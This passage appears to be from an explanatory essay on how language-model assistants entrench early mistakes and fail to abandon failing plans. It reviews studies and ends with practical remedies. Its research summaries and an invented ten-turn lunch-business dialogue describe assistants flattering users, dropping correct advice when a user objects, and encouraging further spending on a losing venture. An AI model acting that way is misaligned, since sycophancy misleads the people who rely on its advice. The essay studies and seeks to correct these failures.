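Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main comparison with five models and found losses ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for the small Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the loss persists when models can look up documents. But *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training closed 75% to 100% of the gap, so the loss is not an inevitable result of writing one token at a time.

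### The transcript should matter more than the effort

An assistant's earlier recommendation exists only in the transcript, so deleting it should make the assistant less likely to keep recommending the same course. Changing the amount of money or work already spent should make little difference.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the harm from earlier replies as an inequality:

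P(correct | U, A) < P(correct | U)

Here U is everything the user has written and A is everything the assistant has written. The inequality means that, on average, the assistant would be more likely to answer correctly if it could not see its own earlier replies.

Li and colleagues tested this on almost 3,000 finished conversations. They replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures (51%) but turned 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. The net gain was 108 correct answers in 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. In a smaller test, filler of the same length as the original replies worked equally well, so the benefit did not come from shortening the text.

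Removing earlier replies does not always help. It lowered scores on programming tasks, perhaps because later requests built on earlier code, and it lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 15 points. Some of the 303 repairs may also have been luck, because a model can answer differently when it tries again. However, in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, most of them chosen because they had gone badly, removing the replies raised the score by 36 points more than trying again did.

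Similar errors occur with real users' messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 150 conversations from a public collection of ChatGPT logs and had GPT-5.2 write a new reply at each turn. Another model judged that 14% of the 729 replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier one. In one example, a user received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first, which introduced a bug.

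When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, the problem disappeared from all 96 replies they retested. This is to be expected, since a model cannot carry over a mistake that is no longer in the conversation. The earlier replies also came from the original logs, so GPT-5.2 was repeating other models' mistakes rather than its own.

Tran found that some errors persist whatever the transcript contains, even in a new chat. In two larger follow-up tests on four models, every approach that withheld the correct answer fixed fewer than 15% of such errors.

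There is less evidence about effort. Bose found that mentioning past spending made almost no difference to one model's decisions, but used only single prompts. A test in conversation would independently vary whether the assistant's earlier recommendation is visible and whether the user has spent $1,000 or $100,000. If changing the sum affects the assistant's advice more than hiding the recommendation does, the prediction is wrong.

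### Accepted mistakes last, and right answers give way

When a user accepts a mistake, the new messages don't contradict it, so the model can keep repeating it by copying earlier text and treating that text as evidence. An objection does contradict it, and post-training seems to make models give objections too much weight. We should therefore expect an assistant to keep an early mistake while the user goes along with it, but to drop even a correct answer when the user objects.

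*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat their mistakes when nobody challenges them. Models answered difficult questions and cited sources, then another model playing the user asked two natural follow-up questions. On questions about research papers, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later ones.

Most of the wrong references did not reappear in later replies, although some follow-up questions may have given the model no reason to cite the same paper. Those that did reappear may come from false information stored in the model's parameters rather than from the influence of the first reply. GPT-5.2 gave fewer wrong references than GPT-5 (166 versus 299) but repeated more of them (34 versus 16), so a more accurate model will not necessarily repeat fewer of its mistakes.

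Unsupported claims became more common from turn to turn in law, medicine and research, but less common in programming, so assistants can also become more reliable as a conversation goes on. Fan and colleagues suggest that programming conversations narrowed from building something to fixing one function, which left less room for making things up.

A model can correct a mistake it has accepted when the user asks it to check the evidence again. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six-turn conversations about photographs, which remained available throughout. Accuracy collapsed after a false premise appeared in the third turn, then recovered substantially in the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the photograph again.

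There is direct evidence that post-training, the training after the initial stage, makes models give in to objections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after correct answers. Models without post-training mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

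However, averages hide large differences between assistants. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with 11 recent models, with and without a user's objection. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user did not object. A mild challenge without an opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge 22. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers in response to either. On arithmetic, one model recalculated and corrected itself under pressure, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work.

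Tang and colleagues found that models that resisted pressure better were also more likely to return to the right position after partly conceding. A model that gives in once may therefore still correct itself later in the conversation.

The prediction would be wrong if assistants corrected unchallenged mistakes as often as challenged ones. It would also be wrong if an objection without reasons made them drop wrong answers but keep right ones, because that would mean the objection had led them to check their answers.

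### A summary can keep the conclusion and lose the reasons

Summaries of long conversations and saved memory notes are more likely to preserve "the user chose plan A" than the doubts and conditions attached to that choice. An assistant that reads only the choice cannot tell how weak the original case was, so it may keep following the plan after the reasons for it no longer apply.

Huang and Zhang provide indirect evidence. They put a verdict on a moral question in the model's turn, choosing one that the model would only occasionally give. When the verdict came without reasons, the model switched back to its usual answer about half as often as it would have if it had ignored the verdict. When the verdict came with reasons, the model switched back a little under 40% as often. The verdict therefore kept most of its influence without the reasons.

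Reasons also made models slightly less likely to change a verdict when a user disagreed. Much of this effect remained when the researchers replaced the reasons with text that claimed careful thought but contained no argument. A summary stating that the assistant chose plan A "after careful analysis" could have a similar effect, even if the analysis was poor.

Huang and colleagues found that summaries can also help. Replacing each earlier reply with one sentence often produced better answers than keeping the full text. This is compatible with the prediction, because a summary can remove distracting details and still preserve a bad decision. *MIRAGE* (2026) similarly reports that agents fail in different ways, not simply more often, after software condenses a conversation.

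To test directly whether losing the reasons for a recommendation matters, researchers could start with a conditional one, for example to open a shop only if 100 customers sign up. They would then replace the conversation with a summary that either includes or omits the condition, and tell the assistant that only 60 people have signed up. If the assistant drops the plan equally often in both versions, losing the condition does not affect its decision.

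### Users and assistants could entrench each other

When a user is committed to a plan, an assistant may agree with it, and the user may mistake that agreement for independent support. Suppose the user thinks the plan has a 60% chance of working. If an independent adviser would endorse 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, endorsements from two such advisers should raise the user's confidence to 91%. An assistant inclined to agree might endorse 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Two endorsements from it should raise the user's confidence to 66% at most, and to less if the second repeats the first.

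A user who treats the assistant as independent will therefore end up at least 25 points too confident. If the user then writes with more conviction, the assistant has a stronger opinion to agree with. This can happen even if neither is defending a past decision, although a user who has already invested in the plan may be.

Studies support several parts of this process. *FIGS* (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic over several turns when given an ordinary prompt. Models' stated views can also change substantially during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and questions about whether to answer risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its position on 54.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%.

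These debates concerned questions on which models often disagree, so the percentages would probably be lower for settled facts. Reading had a smaller effect than debate, changing 13.5% of GPT-5's positions on political questions. Removing the most relevant sentences from the reading material did not consistently reduce the shifts, so the general slant of a conversation may matter as well as its arguments. In tests of one-sided persuasion, models' stated views changed within the first few rounds, but the actions they chose kept changing as the conversation went on. An assistant's advice could therefore become more one-sided after its stated opinion has settled.

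None of these experiments measured whether an assistant's agreement makes a person more committed. Chat logs in which both sides repeat a false belief with growing confidence would be consistent with this effect but would not prove it, because a user who was becoming more certain anyway would produce the same logs. To test it, researchers could have software remove the user's opinions, but not the facts, from half of the conversations before the assistant reads them. The user and the assistant would each estimate the plan's chance of success after every turn. If their confidence rises just as much without the opinions, they are not entrenching each other in this way.

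### A role with something to lose

Developers and users often give an assistant a role, such as a sales director or a co-founder. If models repeat human patterns, giving the assistant a role with a stake in a failing project should make escalation more likely, even though the assistant itself loses nothing. The main evidence is the experiment in which o4-mini played a desperate executive, but it lacked a neutral comparison.

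Researchers could describe the assistant as either a neutral adviser or a co-founder whose reputation depends on the project, then give both versions the same worsening results. The co-founder should not earn more if the project continues. If both versions recommend stopping at the same turn, the described stake has no effect.

### How close is the evidence to ordinary use?

None of these studies followed current assistants and their users through ordinary conversations from start to finish. The table sorts the evidence by how closely it resembles such a conversation. A dash means these studies offer no evidence of that kind.

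| Prediction | Real users' messages | Simulated conversations | Single prompts or short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier replies matter more than effort | Huang and colleagues, for replies only | Laban and Hayashi; Li and colleagues, for replies only | Bose, for money |
| Accepted mistakes last | Huang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Right answers give way to objections | – | Tang and colleagues | Huang and Zhang |
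| Conclusions outlast their reasons | – | – | Huang and Zhang, indirectly |
| Users and assistants entrench each other | – | Debates between models | – |
| A role with a stake encourages escalation | – | – | Barkett and colleagues |

Tests that use real users' messages can still be hard to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' real follow-up questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, but the follow-up questions may have been harder.

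Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could make the results look better or worse. Laban and Hayashi made sure their simulated user eventually supplied all the necessary information, which real users may not do. But a real user might notice a mistake and start a new chat. Li and colleagues kept the user's messages the same after editing the assistant's replies, although a person would probably have responded differently to the new replies.

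The largest extrapolation is from wrong answers to failing projects. The conversation experiments mostly tested answers about facts, calculations and opinions, and none gave the user a project that kept losing money.

### A business plan in ten turns

An invented conversation shows where each prediction would apply, though a real assistant might avoid some or all of the mistakes. In turn 1, a user asks whether to start delivering lunches to offices. The assistant assumes 100 orders a day, each earning $5 after food and delivery costs. Fixed costs are $400 a day, which leaves a profit of $100, so the assistant recommends going ahead. A human adviser would probably ask how many people work nearby before choosing a number, although people also plan too optimistically, as Kahneman's team did.

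In turns 2 and 3, the user asks for a marketing plan and mentions that the offices are half empty on Mondays and Fridays. The assistant moves the advertising to midweek but keeps the estimate of 100 orders. The user has accepted this early guess, so nothing prompts the assistant to check it. A human adviser could make the same mistake but might remember that the number was a guess.

By turn 4, the user has spent $30,000 on a van and kitchen equipment. A human adviser who had recommended the business might now feel responsible for that money. If the first prediction is right, reducing the sum to $3,000 would barely affect the assistant's advice, while hiding the assistant's earlier replies would affect the advice more.

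In turn 5, the user pastes in several long documents, and the software replaces the start of the conversation with a summary. The summary records that the assistant found the business viable, but leaves out that this depended on getting 100 orders a day. A human adviser would also forget details, but might remember having had doubts.

In turn 6, the user reports an average of 60 orders a day, which means a loss of $100 a day. The assistant relies on the summary, calls this a slow start and suggests more advertising. In turn 7, the user writes that the idea has always felt right, and the assistant agrees. The user takes this as a second opinion and orders another van. A close friend might have been just as encouraging, but an accountant would probably have pointed out the loss.

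In turn 8, the user asks the assistant to reply as a co-founder whose reputation depends on the business, and the assistant's proposals become bolder. A human adviser could play the same role but would find it easier to drop it when real money was at risk.

In turn 9, the user asks for a new calculation based only on actual orders. The assistant works out that the business needs 80 orders a day to break even and recommends closing it unless there is a realistic way to reach that number. In turn 10, the user says this seems wrong without giving a reason, and the assistant apologises and withdraws the recommendation. A human adviser would be more likely to stand by the calculation, partly because backing down would be embarrassing. The same concern for reputation can keep people in a failing project, but here it would help them give the right advice.

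## What helps people and models abandon a failing course?

The lunch business needed to close or change once orders had settled at 60 a day. Researchers call reducing commitment to an earlier choice de-escalation. *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses the term for redirecting a project as well as abandoning it. A good remedy should also spare projects that would have worked. Nickel and colleagues treat giving up too early as an error in its own right.

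### A new decision-maker or a fresh session

Letting someone else decide whether to continue is the remedy with the most consistent support in people. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five decision aids on senior executives with a failing new product. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, slightly ahead of a stopping rule fixed in advance, but no aid removed the bias completely. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found conditional support for the same remedy in a working organisation. Turnover among Californian bank managers had a similar effect in Staw, Barsade and Koput's *Escalation at the credit window* (1997). However, a newcomer may not know what the team has already learned.

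The nearest equivalent for a model is a new conversation that contains the work but not the discussion that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, then reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of reported problems that were planted errors with the share of planted errors found.

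| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the work, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole original session | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole original session, including a first review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but it did not clearly beat a single review in the original session (p = 0.26). The first version of Song's paper reported that it beat both. Song later excluded one run of the single review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. With that run included, the difference between the fresh review and the single review would have been significant.

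Language also complicates the comparison, because the model reviewed in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the original ones, and the scoring software matched its findings against Korean descriptions of the errors. Even in the new sessions, the model missed almost three-quarters of the errors. There is stronger evidence for asking a model in a new conversation whether its own work is correct, since Khullar and colleagues found that models ranked their own patches almost perfectly that way.

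### Trying again with a clean context

A new session can also redo the work instead of reviewing it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, describes an agent whose failed attempts stay in its context and make later ones worse. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and each later attempt with a lower probability p₁. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

- With failed attempts kept: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)
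- With a clean context each time: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

In this model, clean restarts always do better if the agent gets more than one attempt, because p₁, the chance of success when earlier failures are kept, is smaller than p₀, the chance from a clean start. Yang applies the formulas to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If p₁ is 0.113, keeping the failures gives a success rate over three attempts of 1 − 0.239 × 0.887², or 81.2%. Clean restarts would give 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%.

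The match with 81.2% is not evidence for the model, because Yang calculated p₁ from that figure. The 98.6% is calculated rather than observed, and it is probably much too high because the formula treats all tasks as equally hard. If 19% of the tasks were beyond the agent and it solved each of the others 94% of the time, it would solve about 76% of tasks on the first attempt and 81% within three attempts, even with a clean context each time.

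Yang also reports on two agents that did restart cleanly. One solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt, so the formula predicts 86.7% within five attempts, but it solved only 49.5%. The household-task experiment, in which deleting failed actions from an agent's record raised its success rate, is better evidence that clearing away failures helps.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies in people. One of the most effective was having them set minimum targets and commit to changing policy if they missed them. But Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that rules executives wrote for themselves did little to reduce commitment, while a predetermined rule worked much better. Perhaps people who write their own rule set the bar too low or find reasons why the rule does not apply.

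Developers can use a rule from outside the agent to decide when to stop it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for bug-fixing agents in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. FailFast, a small separate model, reads the bug description and the agent's last eight steps, then estimates whether the run will fail. Developers choose beforehand what share of successful runs they are willing to stop by mistake. With that share set at 5%, FailFast caught 30.5% of the failing runs of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20.4% of all tokens. At 25%, it caught 68.3% and saved 49.0%.

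At the looser setting, FailFast halted about 39 of every 100 runs, and 16 of those would have succeeded, so stopping alone would have cut the success rate from 67% to 51%. Wang, Lyu and colleagues therefore added RestartSmart, which starts the same model again without the old transcript. It offers the stopped run's edits to the program as an unverified option that the agent can inspect, apply or ignore. They compared this with a cold restart, which carries nothing over. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

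| Per 100 runs of Qwen3.6-27B | Old edits on offer | Cold restart |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Successful runs lost | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Final success rate (66.6% with no stopping) | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| Extra tokens used | 43.8% | 18.2% |

A cold restart lost almost as many good runs as it rescued bad ones. The edits offered account for much of the difference, but timing matters too. RestartSmart lets the agent finish its current change before stopping. Stopping the agent immediately lost 18.8% of the interrupted runs that would have succeeded, compared with 8.8% when it could finish the change.

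Correcting an agent while it works is not a reliable substitute. In the same study, comments from Claude Sonnet 4 during the run raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from the internal activity of three small models, often after a single exchange with the environment. Stopping the runs predicted to fail saved 25% to 60% of tokens, depending on the model and task, while letting about 90% of the eventually successful runs finish. Failures predictable this early can hardly come from attachment to previous work, so early stopping also saves tokens on runs that have nothing to do with escalation.

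Stricter guarantees need more data. To be 95% confident that a rule lets 99% of successful runs continue, developers need at least 299 successful test runs, and the rule must stop none of them. A rule that let only 99% continue would pass this test about 5% of the time, since 0.99^299 is about 0.05.

### Showing the alternatives

Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalate less when they know what else they could do with the money. But information alone may not be enough. It did little for the executives studied by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, even when it highlighted the opportunities they were giving up.

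A diagram of why a plan is failing may help more. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix had business students support a discount strategy for a supermarket chain, told them it was going badly and let them invest up to €1m more. Students without help invested €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of factors affecting the business and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors influence one another. The diagram's effect was moderate (d of about 0.54), but the groups had only 31 to 47 students, and the diagram was not reliably better than the list.

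Software can let an agent return to the moment before a mistake, which no manager can do. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that saves an agent's context and files at every step. A stuck agent can look through a list of earlier points, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed two sets of tasks.

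| After a failed submission | 82 engineering tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 78.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Return to an earlier point | 87.8% | 83.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, a public set of computer tasks, restarting did worse than continuing. In one engineering task, for example, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library but then accidentally overwrote six test files it had to preserve. Restarting recovered the files but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 restarts completed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it overwrote the files, kept its repairs and finished the task.

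In the fairest comparison, Zhuang and colleagues made two copies of each of 50 runs that had failed the same check five times in a row. They told both copies that the approach had failed and asked for a different approach. The copies that could only continue recovered in 8% of cases, and those that could go back to an earlier point recovered in 30%.

Rewinding works only if the files and the context match. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, success on the engineering tasks fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. Without the note, success was 51.2%. But Wang, Lyu and colleagues avoided written summaries because they found that these locked the new attempt into the old reasoning. A note may help when it records what failed and do harm when it repeats the argument for the failed approach, but neither study compared the two kinds of note.

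These results probably overstate how well rewinding would work elsewhere. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had missed, feedback that few real projects would provide. Many of the tasks also involved operations that are hard to undo by ordinary means. AgentRewind cannot undo anything outside the agent's files, such as a message already sent or a call to another company's service.

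### Better reasoning or just more firmness?

Simonson and Staw also found less escalation when people expected others to judge how they made the decision. Judging them on the result tended to increase escalation, which *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* links to anxiety about being evaluated.

Holding people accountable for how they decide, rather than for the outcome, is not a reliable remedy. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* page lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, which failed. They followed the original procedure closely, then ran a second experiment with a stronger version, and found no effect of either process or outcome accountability. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) also dispute that judging the process is always better. The failed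 replication tested only accountability, so it is not evidence against setting minimum targets.

A developer can ask a model to work through a question before answering, or tell it to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, compared such instructions in 23 models. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that several other models all disagreed. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when the others are wrong, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when the others are right. The table shows changes in percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

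| Instruction | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, the strongest earlier method | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Change your answer only for a reason you can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason first, on questions that can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason first, on questions of recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

The methods that demanded an immediate answer all fell close to one downward line on a graph of resistance to bad advice against receptivity to good advice, as did the models' results without special instructions. A model that cannot check an answer cannot tell good advice from bad, so an instruction to be firmer makes it reject more of both. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the instruction about nameable reasons to avoid this trade-off, but it failed to do so.

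With Reflection, the model gains 7.9 points when it is right and the others are wrong, but loses 15.3 when it is wrong and the others are right. Firmness therefore helps overall only if the first situation is about twice as common as the second.

Reasoning first can improve both measures because it gives the model evidence of its own. Both improved only on subjects such as mathematics and physics. On GPQA, a harder science test where the models' reasoning was often wrong, receptivity fell by 10.0 points. Hussain and Nielbo separated the two kinds of question after seeing the overall pattern, so the result needs confirming on new questions. They also presented the disagreement in scripted messages attributed to other models, not to users.

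A devil's advocate, who disagrees for the sake of it, does not help much. Adding one who gave another wrong answer raised models' resistance by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. When a single dissenter gave the right answer, models followed the majority 7.5 points less often. Pala and colleagues describe the evidence that devil's advocates help people as marginal too.

### What a user can do in an ordinary chat

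None of these experiments tested how to get an assistant to abandon a user's failing project. The table gives the closest evidence for each step a user could take.

| Step | Closest evidence | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Put all the current facts in one message in a new chat | Laban and Hayashi | Directly in chat, on tasks with checkable answers |
| Ask for a review in a new chat | Song; Khullar and colleagues | Directly, on planted errors and software patches |
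| Ask for a calculation before mentioning anyone's opinion | Hussain and Nielbo | Multiple-choice questions, with the opinions already in view |
| Go back and edit the message before the mistake | Zhuang and colleagues | Agents working with files |
| Carry over useful work, marked as unverified | Wang, Lyu and colleagues | Coding agents |
| Fix a stopping point before starting | Boulding, Morgan and Staelin; Simonson and Staw | People only |

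The owner of the lunch business could have agreed on a rule with an accountant at the start, such as closing or changing the plan if orders averaged fewer than 80 a day after three months. Once the average was 60, the owner could open a new chat and paste in the rule, the actual orders and the current costs. The owner should leave out the $30,000 already spent but include what the van and kitchen equipment would sell for, then ask for the expected profit from continuing, changing the prices and closing, without revealing a preference.

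A new chat loses the old one's findings, so the owner should also copy over the useful ones, such as the offices being half empty on Mondays and Fridays. They should turn off any memory feature, because it may carry over the old recommendation.

Telling an assistant that its answer seems wrong can make it drop good advice, so an owner who disagrees does better to supply a missing fact or ask for the calculation again. Adding "Wait" may carry the same risk. Tsui tested it only on wrong answers, so those tests don't show whether it makes a model abandon correct ones.
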